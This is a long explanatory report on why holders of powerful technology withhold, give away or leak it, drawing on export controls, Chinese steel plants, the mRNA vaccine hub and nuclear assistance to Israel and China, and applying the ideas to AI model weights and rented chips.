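# Withholding and leaking powerful technology: the historical record and its bearing on AI

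## What can be given, withheld or leaked

Technology transfer is the deliberate handing over of a technology to a group that lacks it. States, firms and laboratories usually refuse to transfer powerful technology to weaker outsiders. They occasionally give it away, and quite often they lose it against their will. Most of what scholars know about this comes from weapons, factory machinery and nuclear material. Governments now apply the tools they used to control those technologies to artificial intelligence.

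Suppose one town has a gun workshop and the next town has none. If the workshop's owner sells the neighbours a gun, they can use it until it breaks. If she hires out her gunsmith to them for a few years, they may learn to make guns themselves, including kinds the workshop never sold. If a thief brings them one of her blueprints, they will have every dimension of the gun but will still need to find out how hot to run the forge. If she lets them bring their own barrels and pay by the hour to use her boring machine, which never leaves the building, they can make good barrels for as long as she allows it.

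The owner's town is the holder of the technology and the neighbouring town is the recipient. Holders and recipients can also be states, companies or research groups. A transfer occurs when the holder hands over the technology on purpose. Denial is a deliberate refusal to share it, whether by secrecy, by law or by a ban on sales. The theft is an example of leakage, the spread of a technology against the holder's will. Writers on the subject often describe the recipient as "less developed", which here means only that it lacks the technology at issue. A people without guns may well be ahead of the gunmakers in navigation or medicine.

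### Equipment, information, skill and access

Equipment, such as a gun, gives the recipient the use of the object but often little else. In the mid-1970s the Pentagon had a panel of engineers, executives and officials, led by Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments, study which American exports did most to help Communist countries catch up. The panel's report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), concluded that reverse engineering, or taking a product apart to work out how it was made, rarely uncovers current methods of design and manufacture, and that officials should therefore judge a finished product by what it can do in the buyer's hands. The panel worried more about what it called keystone equipment, the one unusual machine that completes a production line of otherwise general-purpose tools. A country that already has the rest of the line may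 need only that machine to make the product in quantity.

The blueprint is written information, or explicit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's definition of explicit knowledge as whatever people can put into words or symbols and so store, copy and pass on by impersonal means, in documents or computer files. The main difference from equipment is that it can be copied. A thief can photograph a drawing and leave it where it was, so the holder may never notice, and nobody can recall the copies.

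The gunsmith has tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn through practice and personal contact and that written instructions do not convey. Michael Polanyi, the chemist who brought the idea into the study of science, remarked that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example of the cyclotron, an early atom-smashing machine. Its inventor, E.O. Lawrence of Berkeley, published many papers on it with his group, yet builders elsewhere often failed until they got help from one of his students. Which knowledge is tacit also changes over time. The polymerase chain reaction, a technique for copying DNA, at first depended in each laboratory on one technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine, which newcomers now learn to use instead.

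Time on the boring machine is access without possession. The recipient gets the results of the technology, but the holder keeps the technology itself and can set conditions and monitor what the recipient does. Laboratories that print DNA to order already work this way. The customer sends in a sequence and receives the molecule, and the laboratory can screen the order for anything that might go into a bioweapon. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) uses this example and compares such access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Access is often cheaper for the recipient than buying the machine, but it is precarious because the holder can withdraw it at any time.

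Laws on arms and other sensitive goods also cover the passing on of knowledge and skills. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.32 Defense service*, a "defense service" includes training a foreigner, in the United States or abroad, to design, make, repair or operate a military item. It also includes handing over controlled technical data. The European Union's regulation on sensitive civilian goods, as reproduced by EU Monitor, likewise lists instruction, training and the passing on of working skills as forms of "technical assistance".

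### Four routes to a capability

A recipient can get guns by one of four routes, or by a mixture of them. The holder may transfer the technology, or it may leak through channels such as theft, emigrating workers or captured equipment. The recipient may also invent it independently, or buy it from a rival supplier (another holder willing to sell).

For the rival, such a sale is an ordinary transfer. It needs its own name because it can defeat the first holder's denial even when that holder has leaked nothing. A National Academy of Sciences panel saw this happening to American exporters in 1987. Foreign customers were turning to other sources for goods under US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. The panel attributed this partly to cost and delay, but more to the customers' belief that the United States had become an unreliable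 supplier.

Independent invention is easier the second time, if only because the inventor knows that the thing can be done. The Nth Country Experiment was meant to find out how much easier. The Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked three young physicists with no background in nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* reports, but they produced only written information. The laboratory did not ask them to obtain the nuclear material or machine it.

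The Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb with the help of documents that the spy Klaus Fuchs leaked from the American wartime project. Soviet engineers still had to build an entire nuclear industry and reinvent working practices that the Americans had already developed. By Dennis's account, this took them four years, slightly longer than the American project.

### What training adds

The Soviet experience fits a pattern that recurs across very different technologies, in which the same item is worth more to someone who receives teaching with it than to someone who steals it. This is because a drawing leaves out whatever its author thought too obvious to write down, or did not realise he knew. A pupil who spoils a few gun barrels can show them to the gunsmith and try again, while a thief has nobody to ask and must find each missing step by experiment.

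The Defense Science Board panel described the same loop of request, trial and further request, and thought it normally ran for several years. The panel ranked 17 ways of passing on technology, with turnkey factories, which a supplier builds and hands over ready to run, at the top and trade exhibits at the bottom. It rated three kinds of licence in four industries (airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors). A licence with extensive teaching rated as highly effective in all four. A licence with some know-how but no such teaching rated as middling in most of them, and a bare licence, which confers only the legal right to make the product, rated low in all four. The ranking was expert opinion, and the panel itself called it arbitrary, but the four industry groups had reached closely similar answers.

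Chinese steel plants provide stronger evidence. In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to equip a large group of Chinese industrial projects with its best machinery and to send experts to train the engineers, supervisors and technicians. The programme ran late, and the aid stopped abruptly when the two governments fell out in 1960. By then some plants had received both machinery and training, others had only machinery and blueprints, and the rest had nothing. Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, followed the steel plants among them for four decades. Plants with machinery alone pulled ahead of the unaided plants for about six years, then lost ground, and had no significant advantage after 20 years. Plants that also received training performed about 20 percent better than the machinery-only plants within 20 years, and about 50 percent better after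 40. During China's years of isolation, only the trained plants developed new steelmaking processes and brought in modern machines, which eventually replaced the Soviet ones.

This case involved no theft, so it measures the value of training and gives only indirect evidence of how much a thief would be held back without it. But the plants that received only machinery had about as much as a very successful thief could hope to get. The timing of the split determined which plants missed the training, and the groups had looked similar beforehand, so favouritism toward better plants is unlikely to explain the gap.

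Teaching does not always add so much. The Bucy panel thought teaching worked when the recipient had a clear goal, competent people and an industry able to supply parts and instruments. Someone who only wants to fire a gun can use a stolen one as well as one they were given, until it needs repair.

### The vocabulary of control

A technology is dual-use when it has both civilian and military uses or, in fields such as biology, both helpful and harmful ones. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls* summarises the European Union's list of dual-use items, which includes nuclear materials, lasers, computers and navigation equipment. An export control is a legal requirement to get permission before sending goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. An EU exporter who needs this permission must tell the authorities in which country the item will be used, by whom and for what purpose. Someone who sends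 an item electronically also counts as an exporter.

Lead time is how long a holder stays ahead before others have an equivalent capability. The National Academy of Sciences panel put the lead of the United States and its allies over the Soviet Union at five to ten years. The Defense Science Board held that the whole purpose of controlling strategic technology was to protect lead time, and that any estimate of it had to include both the recipient's current level and its rate of progress. By the board's account, a country with a thin industrial base and little research advances slowly, one with good industry and research on the American scale advances steadily without help, and one that also has foreign teachers advances fastest. Two recipients equally far behind can therefore catch up at very different times.

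In a supplier agreement, several holders of a technology agree to deny it to others, so that a buyer refused by one supplier can't get it from another. During the Cold War, the United States, Japan and every NATO ally except Iceland coordinated their bans on strategic exports to Communist countries through a committee called CoCom. Bucy's panel considered CoCom indispensable but complained that sensitive technology was getting through because of approved exceptions, loose readings of the control lists and perhaps deliberate violations. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a current agreement on conventional arms and dual-use goods, has a more mixed membership, including both the United States and Russia. It has technical contacts with separate supplier groups for missiles and for nuclear goods.

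### The parts of an AI system

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers, its weights. Computers set the weights during training by running the model on enormous quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjusting them slightly to improve its answers. Each step is simple arithmetic, but there are so many steps that developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, need many specialised chips. What the model has learned is stored in the weights, as a file.

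The chips are equipment, research papers and program code are written information, and an engineer's feel for what makes a large training run succeed is tacit knowledge. Most people who use frontier models have access without possession. They type into a web page or an app, the developer's servers run the model, and they receive only the answer. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) calls this hosted access and notes that it generally confines users to what the interface allows and limits what outside researchers can find out. Some developers instead release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

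Weights fit awkwardly into this scheme. They are written information, easy to copy and send, but they are also a tool, as Shevlane points out, because a suitable computer can run them directly, whereas a weapon still has to be built from its blueprint. Somebody with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model with little of the skill that went into training it, and can also retrain it to remove safeguards. The developer can cut off a user of its servers but cannot take back a copy. However, the new owner does not learn from the file how to train a better model. Hosted use also gives something away, since a rival can train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation.

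Chips raise a similar question about possession, because a company can rent time on them over the internet, train a model and keep the weights. US export controls restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China but did not clearly cover rental. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief, traces the gap to advisory opinions, the earliest from 2009, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, did not treat cloud services as something it could control. In mid-November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule to bring controls on remote use closer to those on physical shipment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or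 whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

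## Why holders refuse to share

A holder who turns away a willing buyer gives up the buyer's money, so refusing makes sense only if something outweighs the payment. Some data-centre owners will lose customers under the new American rule on rented chips, and the members of CoCom gave up sales to the Soviet bloc for about forty years. Holders usually have several motives for refusing, and they tend to announce the most respectable one.

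### Lost profit

If the gunsmith teaches the neighbouring town her trade, the neighbours stop buying her guns and may start selling their own in a third town. A large enough fee would make up for this, but people who sell knowledge have trouble collecting one. Arrow (1962) explained this problem, now called Arrow's paradox, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. If the gunsmith wants a year's income for a better way to harden steel, a rival can't tell whether the method is worth that much until she describes it, and by then he no longer needs to pay. Arrow thought buyers might base their offers on what similar secrets had usually been worth, but then the owner of an exceptionally good secret gets an ordinary offer and does better to keep it.

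Even a buyer who pays in full can copy the information for next to nothing and sell it on, so the holder's monopoly may not outlast the first sale. Arrow concluded that, without legal protection, the original owner can keep a monopoly only by using the information himself and sharing it with no one. He considered this wasteful, partly because others might make better use of the information. A patent lets the owner describe an invention openly and still charge for it. But Arrow doubted that any law could protect information completely, because using it in production reveals some of it and employees take it with them when they change jobs.

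Hosted access to an AI model avoids the paradox by letting customers try the model before they pay. Distillation bears out Arrow's remark that using information reveals at least part of it. Manufacturers have long used another solution, moving know-how only within the company. Teece argues in *The Market for Know-How and the Efficient International Transfer of Technology* that this explains much of the importance of multinational firms. The host country gets a factory, but the foreign parent can keep much of the knowledge.

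Whole countries can lose income in a similar way. Krugman (1979), in *A Model of Innovation, Technology Transfer, and the World Distribution of Income*, imagined a world of two regions. Workers in both can make old goods, but only workers in the North can make new ones. Each year the range of goods grows by a fraction i, and Southern producers learn to make a fraction t of the goods that were until then exclusive to the North. In the long run the ratio of new goods to old ones settles at i/t. If R is the number of Southern workers for each Northern one, and σ measures how readily shoppers switch to cheaper goods, then

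Northern wage / Southern wage = (R × i / t)^(1/σ)

as long as the result is above 1.

Some invented figures show how much wages depend on t. Suppose the range of goods grows by 5 percent a year, Southern producers learn to make 10 percent of the new goods each year, R is 8 and σ is 2. Northern wages are then twice Southern wages. If Southern producers learn twice as fast, the ratio eventually drops to about 1.4. For the same total range of goods, a Northern wage buys a fifth less than before, and a Southern wage about an eighth more. Because Southern producers keep learning, the North has to keep inventing just to hold its income steady.

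A government that believes this has a reason to slow the spread of new technology even to people it does not fear. Its firms may disagree, because a firm that sells technology keeps the whole fee while the loss is spread across every worker in the North. This helps explain why British machine makers wanted to export machines that British cloth manufacturers wanted to keep at home. The model is highly simplified, however. Nobody in it chooses how fast goods spread, and the South never invents anything, so the North never gains from having an inventive neighbour.

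### Power, misuse and promises

When two groups may fight, each cares about the gap between them as well as its own wealth. Training a neighbouring town's smiths might make both towns richer, but if the two are quarrelling over a river, the town that shared its skills could regret it, because the extra money would do little to make up for losing the river. The Bucy panel's concern with lead time was of this kind, since a lead is a comparison with someone else. Matthew Kroenig's theory of nuclear assistance starts from the same idea, that a state able to send its forces into a region loses most when someone there gets the bomb.

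A holder may also worry about how a recipient will use the technology, even if it expects the recipient's strength to stay modest. In the early 1980s Iraq bought ingredients for chemical weapons from Western companies through ordinary trade and used the weapons against Iran. Many of these chemicals have innocent uses, so a seller cannot tell from the order alone whether the buyer will make pesticides or weapons. Australia and other exporting countries responded in 1985 with the Australia Group, a supplier agreement on such chemicals.

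Holders also fear resale, even by friends. From the late 1990s the US Congress barred sales of the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, to any foreign government, including Japan, which wanted it and could have paid. Each sale would have given more people access to the aircraft's secrets, under security that the United States did not run.

A recipient may sincerely promise to behave, but the promise has to hold after the handover, when the recipient is stronger and needs the holder less. It also has to bind people who have not yet taken power. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In the 1970s the United States sold nearly 80 F-14 fighters to Iran, then a close ally under the Shah. After the 1979 revolution, the jets belonged to a hostile government. Holders can reduce the problem by keeping the recipient dependent on them, for instance for spare parts. The United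 States cut off the parts, which grounded many of the jets, but Iran kept some of them flying for decades. A holder keeps more control by letting others use a technology without handing it over.

### Blame at home and the cost of teaching

Officials who approve a transfer risk political damage at home. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite from the American firm Loral crashed just after launch, and Loral's engineers helped the Chinese work out why. This became a scandal two years later. Republicans accused President Clinton of favouring a campaign donor by approving another Loral launch, and Congress moved satellite exports to the stricter controls that cover weapons. An official who refuses a licence runs much less risk, because the disappointed customer is abroad and does not vote.

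Even a holder with none of these worries has to bear the cost of teaching the recipient. Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, measured this cost as the value of all the resources a firm uses to get a manufacturing technology working in another country. Much of it is the time of engineers and trainers. Across 26 projects, it averaged 19 percent of the total project cost and ranged from 2 to 59 percent. It tended to be lower when the firm had already set up the same process elsewhere and when the recipient had manufacturing experience.

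These were multinational firms that had experience transferring technology and a business reason to do it. Smaller firms face higher costs, according to Eden, Levitas and Martinez, because of their size and their difficulty in raising money. Teaching an inexperienced stranger presumably costs even more. Training helped the Chinese steel plants most, but it also takes up the holder's best people, so a holder short of staff may offer the drawings without the training.

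### Weighing a refusal

A rough calculation, devised for this report and not taken from the literature, combines most of these motives. Let N be the holder's net loss if the recipient gains the full capability, counting profit, power and the expected harm from misuse. Let P be the payment for sharing it, L the chance that the technology leaks anyway, and T the fraction of its full effect that a leaked version delivers.

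A holder who gives loses N and receives P. A holder who refuses must still expect to lose L × T × N through leakage. Refusal therefore saves the rest, and giving pays only when

P > (1 − L × T) × N

Suppose N = 100, P = 30 and L = 0.9. If a leaked version delivers half the effect (T = 0.5), as a stolen drawing might without someone to teach its use, refusal is worth 55, so the holder turns down the 30. If the leaked version is as good as the original (T = 1), refusal is worth only 10, so the holder accepts the 30.

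With T at 0.5, refusal would be worth 50 even if the leak were certain. So "they will get it anyway" is a weak argument for sharing unless the leaked version would be nearly as good as what the holder could teach. T may also change over time. Anyone who measured it at the machinery-only Chinese plants before their early advantage faded would have greatly overestimated it.

The rule leaves out a good deal. It ignores timing, although a leak in ten years does less harm than one tomorrow. Secrecy costs money to maintain, which makes refusal less attractive than it looks here. Teaching costs make refusal more attractive because they come out of P, and so does blame, because an official who signs away a technology usually suffers more than one who loses it to a thief. L covers only leaks, but the recipient might also invent the technology or buy it from a rival supplier, in which case the holder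 suffers the loss and misses the sale. The rule also treats the holder as a single party, when a firm may collect P while a country bears N.

The rule also treats the payment as fixed, but the recipient can do the same calculation. Suppose the full capability is worth G to the recipient, and a leaked version would give it the same share T of that value. Because the recipient could wait for the leak instead, it should pay at most (1 − L × T) × G for a proper transfer. A likely leak therefore lowers the recipient's highest offer and the holder's lowest acceptable price in the same proportion, and a bargain is possible only if G is larger than N. With T = 1 in the example above, a recipient should offer 30 only if it values the technology at 300 or more. So the prospect of a leak should not by itself turn a refusal into a sale. It can do so if the holder thinks the leak more likely than the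 recipient does, or if the holder's reward comes from somewhere else, such as the trouble that a stronger recipient will cause the holder's enemy.

### Technology promised to the poorest countries

The profit motive is easiest to study where the other motives are weak, as they are with the poorest countries. These countries threaten nobody's military lead, and they most want help with farming, the environment, public health and information technology. Since 1995, Article 66.2 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on patents and other intellectual property, has required richer members to encourage technology transfer to the poorest ones. Poorer countries expected to receive technology in return for protecting foreign companies' inventions.

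Under the article, developed countries "shall provide incentives to enterprises and institutions in their territories" to promote technology transfer to least developed countries (LDCs), which the United Nations classifies by their very low incomes, poor health and schooling, and fragile economies. Watal and Caminero's *Least-developed countries, transfer of technology and the TRIPS Agreement* (2018) points out that this obliges nobody to transfer anything. TRIPS defines neither "technology transfer" nor "incentives". The duty falls on governments, but private companies own most of the technology, as the European Union reminded the LDCs in 2003.

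For the first few years governments did not report on what they were doing. Haiti asked for reports in 1998, some slowly came in, and in 2003 the WTO's members agreed that developed countries should report every year. Moon (2008), in *Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?*, reviewed every report from 1999 to 2007. Governments had listed 292 programmes, of which 90 specifically targeted LDCs in the WTO. Only 64 of those 90, or 22 percent of all the programmes listed, involved any transfer of technology, even though Moon's definition was broad enough to include support for primary schools. Australia had listed about $300 million of aid for better governance. Ireland stated that it was not involved in technology transfer, but argued that its help with basic needs made poor countries better able to use technology that came from others. Only Sweden claimed a direct link between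 Article 66.2 and a particular programme.

Moon's 2011 update, *Meaningful Technology Transfer to LDCs*, again found little evidence that the article had produced significant incentives beyond business as usual. Watal and Caminero counted 239 reports between 2003 and 2016, out of a possible 490 if every EU country had filed its own each year. They note that a country may have helped without reporting it, and some programmes that would have qualified never appeared in the reports. A larger gap is that no LDC had told the WTO of any assessment of whether the incentives had brought it technology. The studies are therefore good evidence that rich governments did little that was new, but weak evidence of how much technology LDCs received.

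The WTO secretariat's account is more favourable. WTO (2023) counted more than 754 programmes in the reports for 2018 to 2020, and every LDC member benefited from some of them. But the count doesn't show whether the programmes would have existed without the article. The LDC Group (2018) complained that implementation still fell short of both the letter and the spirit of the agreement. In April 2026 members were discussing a possible list of voluntary, non-binding incentives (WTO, *TRIPS Council considers technology transfer, digitalization and non-violation complaints*, 2026).

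Fear of new competitors is probably not the main explanation, since few companies are likely to have worried about competition from a country like Lesotho. Transfer is expensive, LDCs can pay little, and the article did not make governments cover the difference. Larger developing countries could offer something more valuable, access to a large market. During the TRIPS negotiations, Brazil asked that patent owners be required to contribute to technology transfer, but it did not get this. As Watal and Caminero observe, China's experience shows that a country with a large market can attract technology, or even force companies to hand it over, whether or not a treaty requires it.

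### The mRNA vaccine hub

By the end of 2020, Moderna and the partners Pfizer and BioNTech had working mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which carry genetic instructions for the body's cells to make a piece of the virus so that the immune system learns to recognise it. Rich countries bought most of the early supply. In June 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) chose a group in Cape Town, centred on a small company, Afrigen, as a hub that would learn to make mRNA vaccines and then teach manufacturers in other low- and middle-income countries. WHO appealed to the drug companies to share their know-how. Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech did not respond, according to Health Policy Watch's *Has South Africa made Moderna’s vaccine?*.

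VOV World's *WHO launches mRNA vaccine hub in Cape Town* reports that the companies declined mainly over intellectual property. In May 2021, Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, had opposed a proposal to suspend COVID-19 patents, arguing that inexperienced producers would start a scramble for scarce raw materials and slow everyone down. Medical News Today's *Drug industry undermining WHO plans for vaccine manufacture in Africa* quotes a consultancy working for BioNTech, which told the South African government that the hub's copying of Moderna's process "should be terminated immediately", supposedly to prevent damage to the South African firms as well as to Moderna.

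The companies offered doses or legal permission instead, but none of their offers would have taught an independent producer how to make the vaccine. Moderna had promised in 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents while the pandemic lasted, which let others legally copy its vaccine. Pfizer and BioNTech arranged for Biovac, the hub's manufacturing partner, to put their vaccine into vials, using active ingredient from Europe. Companies also announced their own factories in Africa. These offers fit the profit motive well. The know-how is worth far more than African sales of one vaccine, because somebody who can make one mRNA vaccine can adapt the process to other diseases.

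*From lab to mass production*, a policy article on licensing mRNA vaccines, concedes that the companies' strategic reasons "can only be guessed". Their experienced staff were also busy in 2021, and a shortage of people to train other manufacturers would have led to much the same offers, so the offers don't prove a strategic motive. AstraZeneca did license its vaccine, which uses an older technology, to the Serum Institute of India, which made more than a billion doses. Transfer was therefore possible during the pandemic, although the institute was already one of the world's largest vaccine makers.

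Afrigen went ahead without help. *‘Our project, your problem?’*, a case study of the hub, recounts how the company used the published sequence of Moderna's vaccine, designed its own manufacturing process and had a candidate within six months. It could not use Moderna's trial results so easily. According to WHO's Martin Friede, in Devex's *Without shared tech, South Africa's mRNA COVID-19 jab faces 2-year lag*, help from an established producer would have sped up the work and spared the hub from duplicating trials. The vaccine worked in mice, hamsters and monkeys, but it never reached the market. According to the Medicines Patent Pool, the Geneva organisation that runs the programme with WHO, the hub has stopped clinical development of the vaccine and now uses its manufacturing process as a basis for others.

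*'Failure was Never an Option'* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Afrigen became the first African facility certified to make such biological products for early clinical trials. By October the hub had completed four demonstrations of the technology for its partners, with three more due by the end of the year. The Medicines Patent Pool set up a separate unit to manage the transfers, but an industry veteran in Health Policy Watch's *WHO's mRNA Vaccine Hub Faces 'Uncertainty and Structural Weaknesses'* objected that the people teaching the technology need to work in the plant transferring it.

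Donors have committed $117 million, and the programme is seeking another €25 million for 2027 to 2030. Finding customers is harder. The hub's partners will probably have to charge more than the large companies do, and their own governments may not pay the difference. South Africa has already passed over Biovac once for a competitor's cheaper pneumonia vaccines, Medical Brief's *Governments’ support urged for purchase of regional mRNA jabs* reports. Biovac is nevertheless expanding with a €75 million loan from the European Union's investment bank, according to ABC News' *South Africa's Biovac aims to dramatically increase vaccine production* (2026). Its new plant will begin with an oral cholera vaccine and go on to polio, pneumonia and meningitis, according to Burger (2026) in *AfDB provides $15m to Biovac for new multi-vaccine production facility*, but none of those vaccines uses mRNA.

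## Why holders sometimes give dangerous technology away

A state with nuclear weapons has stronger reasons to refuse than any vaccine company, because the recipient may one day aim its bombs at the state that helped it. Several states have still helped others build them. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, listed 12 countries that had received such help by 2000. The United States, which built the first bomb, supplied none of them. France supplied five, China and Pakistan three each, and the Soviet Union, Italy and West Germany one each. Two of the 12 had two suppliers.

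The list covers what Kroenig, a political scientist, calls sensitive nuclear assistance: help designing or building a bomb, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help building the plants that make such material. These plants either enrich uranium, which raises the share of the kind that sustains an explosion, or reprocess used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. Kroenig left out power and research reactors, scientific exchanges, and the bombers and missiles that might carry a weapon. He included a case only if at least two sources confirmed it.

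### Who loses when another state gets the bomb

Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, argued that such help depends much more on the supplier's strategic position than on its need for money, which is a common explanation. The key factor in his account is whether the supplier is powerful relative to the recipient, which Kroenig (2010), in remarks on the book, defined as being able to invade the recipient with ground troops.

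When a small country acquires a nuclear bomb, a state that could have invaded it must be more cautious, and its threats to invade become much less convincing. Because its troops can reach the region, that state may also have to fight in any local crisis the new bomb sets off. It has to assign spies and diplomats to watch the new arsenal. If it used to protect the small country, it also loses influence there, since the country can now protect itself. A state too weak to invade or protect anyone in the region has none of these problems, and it may even gain if the stronger state is its rival.

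Kroenig therefore expected a state to be more likely to help when it is weak relative to the recipient, when the two share an enemy, and when it does not rely on a superpower for its own security. Superpowers have interests around the world, so they put pressure on any state that might spread nuclear weapons, and a state that needs their protection has to take that pressure seriously. Argentina, a treaty partner of the United States, considered supplying Libya with reprocessing plants in 1985 but dropped the idea under American pressure, according to George Michael's review of *Exporting the Bomb*.

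Kroenig's conditions all concern N, the holder's net loss in the rough calculation given earlier. N is small for a weak supplier, and it can be negative if the recipient will cause trouble for a shared enemy. When N is negative, the supplier should be willing to give the technology away. Kroenig found that recipients had often paid little or nothing, which is hard to explain if the suppliers were after money.

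He tested the theory on data for 1951 to 2000. The suppliers' strategic characteristics mattered most, and the data did not support economic explanations. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, were also less likely to help, according to Good Authority's summary of the findings, *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008).

His companion study, *Importing the Bomb*, measured how such help affected a country's chances of getting nuclear weapons. Of the 156 countries it followed from 1945 to 2000, nine acquired them, and three of those (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. After allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and type of government, Kroenig estimated that assistance made a country about eight times as likely to get the bomb in any given year. When he compared recipients only with the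 countries that most resembled them, the figure rose to more than 13 times. A country's own industry mattered even more. Countries that made steel and could generate plenty of electricity were about 31 times as likely to get the bomb as otherwise similar countries without that capacity.

These estimates are less certain than they look because they rest on three successful recipients, although the result held when Kroenig dropped each of them in turn. A government that seeks help with a bomb also presumably wants one more than its neighbours do, and none of the measures captures that directly. Kroenig partly addressed this by looking only at the 18 countries that had weapons programmes. Among them, help made success about four times as likely, which is probably the better estimate. But only four of the 12 recipients had built a bomb by the end of 2006, the fourth being North Korea.

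### Objections to the theory

There are so few cases that exceptions to Kroenig's theory matter. West Germany helped Brazil, and Italy helped Iraq, although both suppliers depended on the United States for their defence and neither shared an obvious enemy with its customer. Both had a commercial reason to please their customers, since Brazil was ordering power reactors from West German industry and Iraq exported oil. Kroenig describes his theory as probabilistic, so a couple of exceptions do not refute it, but Wellerstein (2012), in a review of *Exporting the Bomb*, found it hard to see what a probabilistic theory means for any actual decision.

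Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, also objected that the theory treats a state as one person with one set of reasons. His example was Pakistan, where the engineer A. Q. Khan ran a network that supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. According to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, Kroenig argued that senior Pakistani officials backed the network to make trouble for the United States, which had imposed sanctions on Pakistan and no longer protected it. Wellerstein accepted that high officials were involved to some degree but thought it unclear whose strategy, if anyone's, the sales served. A sum that means little to a government may be very tempting to the people who work for it. Michael likewise thought Kroenig had neglected money, which held Khan's network together and seems to have been the main reason for North Korea's nuclear help to Syria.

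Holders also sometimes trade dangerous technology for other technology. In the 1980s China gave Pakistan a bomb design, about 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium and enrichment technology, and Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was working. The two countries shared an enemy in India, as the theory would predict. But China also benefited from the exchange, because Khan gave it knowledge he had stolen in Europe about advanced centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium.

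As China grew stronger, it stopped supplying such help and in 1992 joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it had once opposed. This too fits the theory, because a state with more military reach has more to lose when other states get nuclear weapons. But over the same years China also came to depend much more on trade with the United States, so its growing strength may not be the whole explanation.

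### France and Israel

Wellerstein found the French case the most convincing because historians can read the French government's records. In 1956 France, Britain and Israel attacked Egypt after its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal, and pressure from the United States and the Soviet Union forced them to withdraw. France was also fighting an Algerian independence movement that Nasser supported. In October 1957 the French government agreed to build Israel a large reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert.

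Israel then had little more than an atomic energy commission and plans for a small research reactor, and the United States had refused its requests for sensitive help. French companies built the Dimona reactor, which makes plutonium, and a plant to extract the plutonium from the used fuel. France also gave Israel a bomb design, trained Israeli scientists at its nuclear sites and let Israeli observers attend its nuclear tests. The transfer was unusually complete, combining equipment, written information and teaching. According to Kroenig, Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967.

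The Kennedy administration tried to stop Israel's nuclear programme. American intelligence agencies warned in a 1963 estimate that a clash in the Middle East could escalate by accident into a conflict between the superpowers. France had little to fear from such an escalation because it had no superpower's commitments in the region and had possessed its own bomb since 1960. By the time the agencies understood how far the Israeli programme had gone, the United States had few ways left to stop it.

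But France's help outlasted its motives. Charles de Gaulle, who came to power in 1958, had not made the agreement, and in 1960 he tried to end the French state's part in it. The two governments reached a compromise that let French companies finish the work. Algeria's independence in 1962 removed the main cause of France's quarrel with Nasser, yet Kroenig dates the end of the assistance to 1965. The shared enemy therefore explains well why France began to help Israel, but not why it continued. By 1960 contracts had been signed and the plant in the desert was half built, and some French officials and companies wanted to complete the work.

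### The Soviet Union and China

The Soviet Union had a long land border with China and could have invaded it, so by the first of Kroenig's conditions it should have refused to help China build a bomb. But the two countries shared an enemy, the United States. In October 1957 the Soviet government promised China a sample atomic bomb and the technical data to make more. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had survived an attempt to remove him that summer and wanted Mao Zedong's support. The following year China shelled islands held by Taiwan, an American ally, and Soviet leaders feared that the United States would attack the Chinese mainland, which a stronger China might deter.

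From 1958 to 1960 the Soviet Union trained Chinese technicians and delivered key parts, officially on loan, for an enrichment plant at Lanzhou and a plutonium plant at Jiuquan.

By then the two governments were quarrelling. Mao took a Soviet proposal for a joint submarine fleet as an attempt to control China's coast, and his casual remarks about surviving a nuclear war alarmed Khrushchev. Khrushchev was also hoping to agree on a nuclear test ban with the United States and Britain. On June 20, 1959, the Soviet leadership wrote to China that it would not send the sample bomb for the time being, citing the test-ban talks. In July 1960 it announced that it was recalling all its experts from China. They left within weeks and took many of their drawings. Michael writes in a review that China did receive a prototype weapon, but Kroenig does not list one among the things China received.

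Chinese engineers finished the Lanzhou plant with the equipment they already had. The plant produced the uranium for China's first bomb, which exploded on October 16, 1964. The programme's code name was 596, after the year and month of the Soviet letter. The recall of experts did less damage to the bomb programme than to the steel plants, probably because the Chinese government gave the programme its best scientists and priority for all other resources. By the late 1960s the Soviet government was considering an attack on the arsenal it had helped China build.

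Kroenig argues that Soviet leaders at first thought the trouble for the United States outweighed the drawbacks of helping China, and later decided that a nuclear-armed China would damage their own interests in Asia. This is plausible, but the theory would have fit a steady refusal equally well, because it does not specify how much a common enemy has to matter before a powerful state will help. The Soviet leaders misjudged the timing. They gave China equipment that would last for decades because of an alliance that had less than three years left. Once they changed their minds, they could withhold the sample bomb and recall the teachers, but they could not get the plant back.

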